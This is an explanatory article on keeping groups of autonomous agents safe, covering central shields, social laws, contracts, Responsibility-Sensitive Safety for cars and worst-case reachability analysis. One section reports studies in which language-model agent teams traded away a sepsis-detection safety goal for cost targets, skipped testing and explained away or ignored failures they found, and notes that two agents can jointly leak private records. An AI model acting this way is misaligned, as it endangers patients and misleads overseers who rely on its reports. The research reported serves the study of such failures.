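# Keeping groups of agents safe: central rules, contracts, shared responsibility and worst-case analysis

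## Why safe individuals do not make a safe group

Multi-agent safety is the study of how to prevent harm when several machines that choose their own actions share the same surroundings. The machines may be warehouse robots, self-driving cars, drones, or software agents built on language models. The field draws on control engineering, the theory of concurrent programs, and artificial intelligence. Its central difficulty is that the safety of one machine's action often depends on what the others do at the same moment. For example, if two cars are side by side in the left and right lanes of a motorway, either can safely move into the empty middle lane, but they will collide if both move at once.

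Engineers have approached this problem in different ways. Some put one controller in charge of the whole group. Others design each machine to handle the worst possible behavior from every other machine. Many approaches fall between these two. Comparing them requires a few definitions, most of which predate the current interest in AI agents.

### Agents, states and safety filters

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The state is the set of variables, such as positions and speeds, from which one can predict the result of a given choice of actions. A joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at the same moment. The number of possible joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten warehouse robots that can each wait, drive forward, turn left, turn right or handle a shelf have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions in a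 single state.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a precise definition of safety, modelling a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs within some finite opening stretch, and nothing that follows can undo it. A progress property, called liveness in the literature, requires that something good eventually happens, such as every vehicle reaching its goal. No finite stretch of a run can violate a progress property, because the good thing may still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the combination of a safety property and a progress property. For example, "cross the junction without a crash" combines "never crash" and "eventually cross". The distinction matters in practice because a group of vehicles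 can satisfy the safety property by never moving.

Some safety properties concern one agent at a time. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes obstacle avoidance and speed limits as local properties of this kind. Keeping the robots apart is a global property. It requires ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > r for every pair of robots, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions and r is the minimum distance. Neither robot in a pair controls both positions.

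A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the ideal version. The designer first lists the failures, such as a drone hitting a wall. The safe set is then all the states from which the agent can avoid failure for all future time. The filter passes an action unchanged if the next state will be in that set and overrides it otherwise. Checking only whether the next state is a failure would be too late for a drone already flying at the wall too fast to stop.

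One kind of safety filter, called a shield, lists the allowed actions in every state. Engineers compute it in advance from a model. Other filters rely on a fallback, a safe manoeuvre kept in reserve, such as braking to a stop. They allow an action only if the fallback will still be possible afterwards. A third kind uses a barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe. The filter limits how fast the function's value may fall towards zero, which limits how fast the agent may approach danger.

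A method is conservative if it forbids many actions that would have been safe. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and left by the off-ramp instead. They also stress that no filter offers absolute safety. A filter rules out certain failures under stated conditions, including conditions on how nearby agents behave. For a drone alone over a field, the conditions are mostly limits on wind and sensor error. A second drone's behaviour is harder to bound than wind because the drone chooses its actions, and its choices may depend on what the first drone does.

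### The smallest example

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a two-agent example that shows most of the problem. Agent 1 picks p₁ and agent 2 picks p₂, each either 0 or 1. Only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait". The team earns the most reward at (1,0), perhaps because the first robot carries the urgent order.

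Suppose one central safety filter observes everything and controls the agents' joint action. It can allow all three safe pairs, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and block only (1,1), so the team gets its best outcome.

Without the central filter, each agent has its own menu, and agent 1 must choose without knowing what agent 2 is choosing at that moment. If agent 1 picks 0, the pair is safe whatever agent 2 does, but if it picks 1, the pair is safe only when agent 2 picks 0. To guard against every choice agent 2 could make, agent 1 must therefore remove 1 from its menu. The same is true of agent 2, so only (0,0) is left, which prevents a crash but also keeps both agents out of the aisle.

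The agents cannot safely both keep 1 on their menus, even though each action belongs to some safe pair. If they do, agent 1 may enter because (1,0) is safe while agent 2 enters because (0,1) is safe, and the result is (1,1), which is unsafe. Separate menus always permit every combination of their entries, so the permitted pairs form a full rectangle. The three safe pairs form a square with one corner missing, so no pair of menus can permit exactly those three. The largest rectangles that fit inside that shape hold two pairs each, and somebody has to decide which one to use.

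The agents can solve this problem with a promise, which is a restriction on an agent's program that designers can check before deployment. Suppose agent 2 promises always to pick 0. Agent 1 can then have both 0 and 1 on its menu, the possible pairs are (0,0) and (1,0), and the team can again reach its best outcome without the agents exchanging messages. The promise also rules out (0,1), which was safe, so if the urgent order turns up at the other end of the aisle, the wrong agent has made the promise. Adalat and colleagues use a learning method to choose among promises that they have checked in advance.

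Guarding against every possible move by other agents can be too cautious, and sometimes it is impossible. Adalat and colleagues also tested a simulated warehouse in which an empty robot must not keep standing in front of one that carries a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot clears the way depends on both robots' moves in the same step. In some states, none of its actions meets the requirement for every move the carrier could make, so its menu of allowed actions can become empty. No set of independent menus exists for this requirement.

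### The same gap in teams of AI agents

The gap between individual and group safety also appears beyond the two-by-two example, in systems that nobody built to exhibit it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that if a forbidden capability requires two others at once, and two agents each hold one of them, the agents can reach the forbidden capability together even though neither can reach it alone. For example, if one agent can read private records but not send mail, and another can send mail but not read the records, together they could send the records out. The mathematics is deliberately minimal, but it means that testing each component by itself gives no formal guarantee about the whole.

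Experiments with language models also suggest this. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on the business goals but were worse at following the ethical standards that developers train into models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, and the researchers made sure no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight programmers built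 the program than when a single agent did. With the older Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

These numbers are limited evidence because the single agent is a reference point rather than a correct answer, all five models came from one company, and Mythos Preview showed the smallest gap of the five on another task. How the gap arose is more informative than its size. Agents in a team worked only on their own modules, were less likely to test the assembled program, and often explained away or ignored the failures they did find. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help, but a written safety specification for the whole system did when one agent had the duty and authority to make the system meet it.

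A group of agents can fail even when no agent neglects anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they polled the system up to 30 times a second. A single job request does no harm, but one run produced 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy such systems to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when every agent has passed its own evaluation.

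### Who decides, and what each agent assumes

The approaches differ in who decides which actions are allowed and in whether each agent assumes the others will obey, keep their promises, do their share, or attack. The table compares them on both points for the aisle example. Central control has two rows because it comes in two versions.

| Approach | Who decides | Assumption about the others | Pairs left in the example |
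|---|---|---|---|
| Central control: one filter | One component, for all agents, at every step | They carry out its decisions | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Central control: common rules | A designer, in advance | They obey the same rules | (0,0), (1,0) if the rule is "agent 2 gives way" |
| Contracts | Each agent, within its guarantee | They keep their promises | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Responsibility shares | Each agent, within its share | They do their share | (0,0), (1,0) if agent 2 bears the whole duty |
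| Worst-case analysis | Each agent alone | They may attack | (0,0) |

Three rows end in the same two pairs, so behaviour alone does not distinguish these approaches. A responsibility share is the part of a joint safety constraint that one agent must satisfy by its own action. Shares are more interesting when choices are a matter of degree. Suppose each robot can pick any speed between 0 and 1, and the aisle is safe as long as the two speeds add up to at most 1. Shares of 0.5 each keep the pair safe, and so do shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Worst-case analysis, which computes what an agent can safely do if all others act to cause harm within their physical limits, has to assume that the other robot moves at speed 1, so each robot must stand still.

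The word "centralised" is ambiguous here. Garg and colleagues use it only for systems in which a central node collects information from all agents and decides for each of them. They note that the literature has no settled usage for its opposites, "decentralised" and "distributed". But a designer can also write one set of rules centrally and leave each agent to apply it alone, as with traffic law. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied such rules for mobile robots and called them social laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) places them between full centralisation and full decentralisation, because the agents work individually within common constraints. Below, "central filter" means the single decision-maker and "common rules" means the shared rule set.

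Common rules work only if agents follow them. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that the theory of social laws assumed obedience, and that if each agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational for an agent to follow. Whether it is reasonable to assume obedience therefore depends partly on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings for AI agents: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations accept a shared framework, or agents meet in the open with no common authority. It treats distrust as the default in the open setting.

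"Contract" has two meanings as well. In systems engineering, a contract is a logical pair of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component gives if the assumption holds (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, *Contracts for System Design*, 2018). Agent 1's side of the aisle contract is that, assuming p₂ is always 0, the pair (1,1) never occurs. If the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies. Reid and colleagues use the word in its ordinary legal sense, for arrangements between organisations. Here, "enforceable agreement" means an arrangement of that sort with payments, penalties or technical blocks that make agents keep it, and "contract" means only the logical pair.

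### How to compare the approaches

The strength of a method's guarantee is the first measure to consider, because a method that uses few resources is of little use if it guarantees little. Hsu and colleagues distinguish robust guarantees, which hold for every disturbance within stated bounds, from probabilistic ones, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ and so allow rare failures even when the model is right. Garg and colleagues add a more difficult test, which is whether the assumptions behind a theoretical guarantee hold in practice.

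Worst-case analysis is the most conservative method in the aisle example. It keeps only one of the three safe pairs, while the promise keeps two and the central filter keeps all three. But this count can mislead, because a different promise, "agent 1 always picks 0", also keeps two pairs yet rules out the only one the team wanted. Adalat and colleagues therefore judge contracts by the reward the team earns, not by how many actions they allow.

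Keeping a group safe takes work both before deployment and while the agents act. At design time, somebody must compute and check the rules, which may become infeasible for large groups because they have so many joint actions. At run time, a central filter needs current information from all the agents and must return a decision before each step, whereas the promise in the aisle needs no messages.

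The last measure is what happens after a breach, when an agent fails to keep its guarantee or do its share, whether by fault, error or intent. If agent 1 relies on agent 2's promise and enters, but agent 2 picks 1, the outcome is (1,1). If agent 1 had guarded against everything agent 2 might do, the same breach would have led to (0,1), which is safe, but the team could never have reached (1,0).

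## One rule set for every agent

In the aisle example, only the central filter kept all three safe pairs. More generally, given a model of the agents and their surroundings, engineers can compute a central filter that allows every joint action that any safe filter could allow. Common rules allow fewer of these actions, but the agents need no controller while they act.

### Computing a central filter

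The model lists the possible states, the joint actions available in each state, and the states that may follow each joint action. Several states may follow the same joint action because the agents do not control everything around them, such as a person walking through the warehouse.

The computation starts from the set of all states in which nothing bad has happened. It removes every state from which no joint action is certain to keep the group inside the set. Removing states can leave others without such an action, so the computation checks the remaining states again until a pass removes nothing. In each remaining state, the filter allows exactly those joint actions that cannot lead outside those states.

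Suppose two shuttles drive towards each other on a single track. In each time step, a shuttle can keep its speed or change it by 1 metre per step, up to a top speed of 3, and then moves at the new speed. The shuttles cannot reverse, and they collide if the gap between them shrinks to zero. The first pass removes, for instance, the state in which the gap is 2 metres and both shuttles have speed 2. Even if both brake, each moves 1 metre and they collide. The second pass removes the state with a gap of 6 metres and both shuttles at speed 3. If both brake, each moves 2 metres, which puts them in the state that the first pass removed, and every other joint action is worse. A third pass removes nothing more. The state with a gap of 7 metres and both shuttles at speed 3 survives, because the shuttles can brake together and stop with 1 metre to spare.

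At top speed and 10 metres apart, the shuttles are in the same situation as the robots in the aisle. At least one must brake, and either may keep its speed if the other brakes.

The agents never run out of options under this filter, since every remaining state has at least one allowed joint action. The filter also forbids only what it must. A forbidden joint action may lead to a removed state, from which no later choices can guarantee safety, so every other safe filter has to forbid that action too. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) therefore calls such a filter minimally interfering. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) make the same point in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*: there is exactly one most permissive shield, and it allows whatever at least one safe shield allows. As the aisle example showed, separate menus have no single most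 permissive version.

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built central filters of this kind for groups of agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, two robots stand in neighbouring cells of a grid, and each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions cause a collision. The filter allows the other six, including those in which both robots move the same way and one enters the cell the other is leaving. If each robot had to guard against every move the other could make, the only joint action left would be to move apart.

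When the agents propose an unsafe joint action, this filter replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. If the left robot stays and the right robot tries to drive into it, the filter makes the right robot stay too and gives it a small penalty to learn from. In the experiments, the filters kept the agents safe throughout learning without making their learned behaviour worse.

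The time needed to compute a shield grows in proportion to the number of states, according to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations of positions. A coarse model helps, and it can be enough because the shield only has to predict violations, not plan routes. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that a search-and-rescue team could build its shield from low-resolution satellite images of the terrain. Even so, computing one shield for a whole group can take hours.

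### Laws in place of a controller

Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted an alternative to a single controller because Stanford was planning a building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Nobody would want to reprogram all the robots whenever one joined or left. But without common rules, the robots would have to negotiate at every step or flood a central arbiter with requests. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents all head-on collisions without negotiation or an arbiter.

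How much a law must restrict the robots depends on what they can perceive. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered robots that move on a grid of n rows and n columns and receive destinations at unpredictable times. If the robots cannot sense one another, a safe law can make them all follow the same winding route through every cell without stopping. The robots never collide, but one may have to go around the whole grid, about n² steps, to reach a neighboring cell.

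A better law is possible if the robots can see one cell in each direction. Under this law, robots travel on a coarser grid of one-way lanes laid over the floor, pass through junctions in order of arrival, and follow a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. A trip that would take t steps on an empty floor then takes at most about t + 2n steps, so a trip of length n can take up to about three times as long as it would alone. This result holds only if there are few robots compared with the size of the grid.

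These laws were written by hand, which raises the question of whether a computer could find them. Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint as a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where φ is true. A social law is a set of these constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer also names focal states, which agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents legally do. The law must therefore leave agents the actions they need while preventing them from blocking one another.

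Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses a standard logic puzzle: given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the puzzle into a task in which an agent must pass through a chain of states, with one step for each clause. The agent can take a step using an action named after any part of the clause, but the action "x" works only if the law forbids "not x", and vice versa. A law that lets the agent reach the end of the chain therefore solves the puzzle.

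The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because designers have to find a law only once, before deployment, and the problem is tractable for agents with enough structure. For example, a robot's state may split into components such as location, orientation and arm position. A computer can then find a useful law in polynomial time if each component has a small fixed number of values and only a few laws affect how it changes. The size of the problem also depends on the states of one agent, not the whole group, because the model represents the other agents only through the laws they obey. This moves some of the difficulty to an earlier step, in which somebody must work out what each law allows an agent to expect of the others.

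Useful laws can be stricter than necessary. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) looked for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their abilities or goals change. This resembles the most permissive filter, but there can be more than one best law. In the aisle, for example, "agent 1 gives way" and "agent 2 gives way" are equally strict.

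### A rule for following another car

Road traffic already has common rules, but they are often too vague for software. For example, drivers must take reasonable care, and courts decide afterwards what that meant. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define this duty mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

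RSS starts from the observation that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars on all sides, cannot escape if they close in on it. A car that had to avoid such situations could never leave the parking lot. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash. It has five informal rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

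The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe distance between two cars that drive in the same direction:

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

The table defines the symbols. The last four values are an example from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), which explains the logic behind RSS. The speeds are typical of a motorway.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
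| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking | 0.3 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking that the rear car must then apply | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking that the rear car expects of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes the worst case the rule allows for, in which the front car brakes at rate B while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only b. During the response time, the rear car covers 30 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3², or about 9.1 metres, and reaches 30.6 m/s. It needs another 30.6²/8, or about 117.0 metres, to stop. The front car stops after 30²/16, or about 56.3 metres. The rear car must therefore stay 9.1 + 117.0 − 56.3, or about 70 metres, behind.

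The rule assumes that the front car does not reverse and does not brake harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 45 metres. A rear car that kept exactly the required distance and braked no harder than the rule requires would then hit it, because the gap would be about 11 metres too short. A larger B makes such cases rarer but makes driving more timid. With no limit on B, every car would have to allow for the one in front stopping instantly, and the distance in the example would rise to about 126 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, since they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

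If the distance falls below d, the rear car must respond. It may keep accelerating at up to a for the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision first shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so only those moments need checking. The rest of the proof is by induction over time. Each dangerous period begins from a safe distance, and the response ends it without a crash, with the cars at a safe distance or the rear car stopped.

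A car can apply the rule to each of its neighbours separately. Each check sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and if it obeys the lowest limit, it satisfies them all. This depends on how the rules are worded. If they also required a front car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others could be required to accelerate and brake at the same moment, and resolving the conflict would mean considering all the cars together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid such conflicts and prove that if every car on a multi-lane road complies, no two will collide.

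### From formula to proof and standard

In Hasuo's account, an RSS rule is a pair (C, P), where C is a condition the car can check immediately from current positions and speeds, and P is a proper response, a fallback in the sense used above. Whenever C is true, carrying out P from that moment on must avoid a collision. While carrying out P, the car must also follow the five informal rules, so that others can rely on it in the same way.

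With a list of such rules, a car complies if at every moment some condition C is true or the car is carrying out a response P that it began while the matching C was true. Hasuo proves that a compliant car does not collide if the others respect the five rules, so each car's safety depends on the others' conduct. Hasuo describes the five rules as contracts between road users, and unlike the promise in the aisle, they apply equally to everyone.

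The second requirement has a weaker basis. The five rules are informal, and Hasuo says the argument that they meet this requirement is not a theorem in the rigorous sense. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) have since checked the first requirement more strictly. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, they used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars in a single lane do not collide under RSS. They also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that detect when a real car's behaviour departs from the model.

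Official standards have adopted the idea of explicit assumptions, but they do not prescribe the RSS formula. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, issued the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. The value of B is an assumption of this kind. IEEE's working group says the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

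Work on the standard has continued slowly. According to IEEE (2026), a guide to applying it, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025. IEEE 2846a, an amendment that covers more scenarios and road users, was on sale as an approved draft by May 2026. Eight companies had a vote in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye.

### What a single rule set offers

A proof about a shared rule can replace an enormous amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To show that by driving, a company would need about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every software change. A flawed car could still easily pass the test, because if a car has an accident with probability p in each hour, the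 chance that 1/p hours pass without one is at least e⁻², or about 14%, and is close to 37% when p is small.

Hasuo notes that once somebody has proved a rule correct, engineers can use it for decades and add other rules to it. The proof covers only the car's decisions, so engineers still have to test whether the car detects its surroundings correctly.

Common rules also make it easier to assign blame. If no collision can happen when everyone complies, then any collision means somebody broke a rule, and Hasuo suggests that whoever broke it should be liable. Manufacturers would like this, because their liability for self-driving cars is otherwise hard to predict. But whether the blame is fair depends on the parameters. Under the definitions of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a front car that brakes harder than B while the rear car is too close has not responded properly, even if it brakes for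 a child, and a court might well disagree.

A shared rule set also removes the need for agents to negotiate. Two robots that both keep right can pass each other without exchanging a message or knowing who built the other. This matters most when agents have different owners and join or leave the group without notice.

### Objections and replies

A central filter needs to know the state of every agent, and that information may be late or missing. Yang (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that most existing techniques either assume a shared view of the global state or use local filters without memory. One way around this is to compute the filter centrally and run it locally. Yang does this by giving each agent a filter that tracks every global state consistent with what the agent has seen so far. In a path-finding test,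 this greatly reduced collisions, but the agents lose some freedom, as with the separate menus in the aisle. Common rules require less information. An RSS car needs to observe only its neighbours, though it must measure their positions and speeds accurately.

If a central filter breaks down, the whole group also loses its protection at once. Designers can limit the harm by giving the agents a fallback that needs no coordination. In the shuttle example, the filter keeps the pair in states from which both can still brake to a stop, so they can do so if they lose contact with it. This fallback does not work everywhere. In the warehouse, an empty robot that stops may block a loaded one, which the rules forbid.

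Common rules have no central component that can break down, but a mistake in the rules affects every agent. For example, the first published derivation of the RSS distance contained a small error, which an engineer at a car-parts company found and reported on LinkedIn. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) then gave a corrected derivation. Defenders of common rules can reasonably count this in their favour, since an outsider could find the error only because the rule was public and short enough to check by hand.

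The objection that rules miss cases is harder to answer. RSS needs a separate rule and proof for each type of situation, and Hasuo concedes that the number of situations is huge. The proposed remedy is to let a complex controller drive the car as long as some RSS condition holds, and have a simple one take over with the proper response when the condition is about to fail. The simple controller then protects the car in every situation that has a rule, so even an incomplete set of rules is useful. In the remaining situations, the car relies on the complex controller without any guarantee, and these may well be the unusual and dangerous ones.

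Shields have a form of the same weakness, because they protect only against what their model contains. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the computation deliberately counts as safe every state where the model has proved wrong, since the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold when the model is wrong.

Every set of road rules has a gap because human drivers will not keep to a formula. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes building a version of RSS into human-driven cars as a mild braking aid that drivers could switch off. The formal guarantee would still hold only if everyone complied.

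Finally, a group that never moves breaks none of these safety rules. Social laws address this by definition, because a law counts as useful only if agents can reach their goals under it. Shields can cover progress to some extent. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that blocks any action after which the agent could no longer meet its full specification, including its progress requirements. But a shield cannot force an agent to go to its goal, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes. It can guarantee success only for agents that behave fairly, which roughly means they do not neglect any allowed action forever.

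RSS has no such guarantee. Its designers wanted cars to drive with agility but, as Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rules of the Road*, did not prove that they would. Cai and colleagues designed a common protocol for self-driving cars and proved that it is safe in all traffic and that every car reaches its destination when traffic is sparse. Cars take turns, with those ahead going first, and every car must always be able to brake safely to a stop. If several cars want to make conflicting lane changes, they settle the order with a token system. To follow the protocol, however, cars must know their neighbours' intentions and exchange requests with them, so they lose part of the advantage of acting without negotiation.

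## Treating every other agent as an opponent

The protocol that Cai and colleagues designed works only if every car follows it and answers its neighbours' requests. Worst-case analysis doesn't require this cooperation. An agent needs to know where the others are and how hard they can accelerate or turn, but not what they intend, who built them or whether they keep promises. If it can stay safe against the most harmful thing they could do, it is also safe when they are faulty, badly programmed, hijacked or careless, and nobody has to find out which. The agent doesn't rely on messages, which could arrive late or which an attacker could jam. Each owner can also do the analysis alone, which suits agents that move in the same space but whose owners have no other connection.

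### A game against everyone else

The analysis treats the situation as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player is the agent, and the other controls all the remaining agents at once. The agent tries to keep its distance, and its opponent tries to close it. Designers can use this model without believing that the other agents really conspire, because they want a result that would hold even if those agents did.

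The calculation resembles the one for a central filter, except that the other agents now count among the things beyond control.

Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest other agent minus the minimum allowed distance. A negative margin means a failure has happened. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin between time t and the end of the period, T, if both players do the best they can. If V is negative, the opponent can force a failure, even if none has happened yet. If V is positive, the agent can prevent a failure whatever the opponent does.

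When time passes in steps, a computer can work out V backwards from the last step, where it equals l(x). For each earlier step,

V(x, t) = min{l(x), max_u min_w V(x′, t + 1)}

where u is the agent's action, w is the opponent's, and x′ is the state that follows. The agent picks the action with the best worst outcome. The outer minimum ensures that a failure now still counts if the margin recovers later. The opponent may respond to the agent's choice, as in the aisle, where any robot that enters has to expect the other to enter as well.

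With ever shorter steps, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, and the method is therefore known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Chen, Kingston and Qureshi (2025), in *NeHMO*, a study of robot arms that share a workspace, use it in this form:

∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here f gives the rate at which each state variable changes, and ∇V gives the effect of each variable on V. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. If the opponent can lower V, a longer game is worse for the agent, and the equation gives the rate at which it gets worse. If the agent can keep V from falling, extra time doesn't change V. The states where V is negative form the backward reachable tube, the set from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision.

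### Two satellites on one orbit

Hui, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, applied this method to two satellites in the same circular orbit, about 500 km up. The controlled satellite tries to keep a minimum separation and can accelerate at up to 0.1 m/s² in each direction. The other has unknown intentions and may fire its engine in any way that keeps its acceleration within 0.05 m/s² in each direction. The state consists of four numbers, two for the relative position in the orbital plane and two for the relative velocity.

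A simplified version can be solved by hand. Suppose the satellites move along a straight line and orbital effects are negligible. Let s be the distance left before they violate the minimum separation, and v the speed at which they approach each other. In the worst case, the controlled satellite thrusts away at 0.1 m/s² while the other thrusts towards it at 0.05 m/s², so v falls by only 0.05 m/s each second. The gap shrinks by v²/(2 × 0.05) = 10v² before the satellites stop approaching, so the value function is V = s − 10v². At 2 m/s, the controlled satellite needs 40 metres. It can stay safe with 50 metres left, but with 30 the other satellite can force a violation.

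This V satisfies the equation. If the period is long enough, V does not depend on t, so ∂V/∂t is zero. V rises by 1 for each metre of s, which shrinks at rate v, and falls by 20v for each m/s of approach speed, which changes at rate w − u. Under best play, V therefore changes at a rate of −v − 20v(0.05 − 0.1), which is also zero.

The safe distance in this example also depends heavily on the assumed limits. If the other satellite coasted, 20 metres would be enough, so guarding against an attack doubles the distance. If its engine were as strong as the controlled satellite's, the approach speed might never fall, and no distance would be enough. Hui and colleagues chose 0.05 to represent limited rogue thrusting. Worst-case analysis can be done without trusting the other operator, as long as the figure for the strength of its satellite's engine is correct.

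For the full problem, Hui and colleagues compute V numerically and use the boundary of the unsafe set to decide when the satellite should evade. The satellite flies normally until it reaches the boundary, then evades by changing altitude, braking or accelerating, and returns to its slot afterwards. The guarantee holds only for a simplified model that leaves out motion across the orbital plane, and only if the satellite uses the best possible evasive thrust. The simulated satellite instead steers by a simpler feedback law. They report no collision rates or computing times.

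### What each extra agent costs

The usual way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space and store a value at each point. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, does this for a pendulum balanced upright, which has two state variables and no opponent. The computation took about a minute on a laptop with a grid of 101 by 201 points. With 100 points per dimension, a problem with d dimensions needs 100ᵈ points. Two satellites need four dimensions because only their relative motion matters, but each further satellite adds four more.

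| Satellites | Dimensions | Cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10⁸ | 0.4 gigabytes |
| 3 | 8 | 10¹⁶ | 40,000 terabytes |
| 4 | 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

A coarser grid helps a little. With 20 points per dimension, three satellites need about 26 billion cells, which a large computer can hold, but cells five times as wide make the boundary less precise, and the guarantee depends on that boundary. An agent that trusts no other agent can act alone, but its designers still have to consider every combination of positions and speeds, as do the designers of central filters.

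### Neural networks instead of grids

A neural network can replace the grid, which avoids storing a number for every cell. It is trained on randomly chosen states until its output nearly satisfies the equation, so nobody needs to know the correct values in advance. However, its output is not guaranteed to be right everywhere.

Chen and colleagues trained such a network for pairs of six-jointed robot arms, which together have 12 dimensions. Each arm then plans its own movements, assuming that the others will move in the most dangerous way for a fraction of a second. In simulated tests with two arms, both reached their goals in 92% of trials and collided in 2%. With CHOMP, a central planner that optimises all the arms' paths together, the arms collided in 14% of trials, and computing a plan took about 16 times as long. CHOMP does not guarantee safety, so this comparison is not evidence against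 central filters.

A harder test paired an arm that used the method with one that ignored everything around it. The arms collided in 39% of trials, compared with 6% when both used the method. Some collisions with the unresponsive arm may have been unavoidable, because it could hit the other arm's fixed base. Even so, the result falls far short of the promised safety against any behaviour, and Chen and colleagues list the loss of formal guarantees as a limitation.

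In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) solved a ten-dimensional game in which two pursuers chase an evader around an obstacle. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁰ cells. Pursuers using a standard controller never caught the learned evader in 50 trials, but they caught 36% of evaders using that same controller. The learned pursuers caught the learned evader in 42% of trials. There is no exact solution to compare against, so these results show only that the learned strategies beat the standard controller, and they may not be the best possible. The method also handled problems with 40 and 80 dimensions, but these had no opponent.

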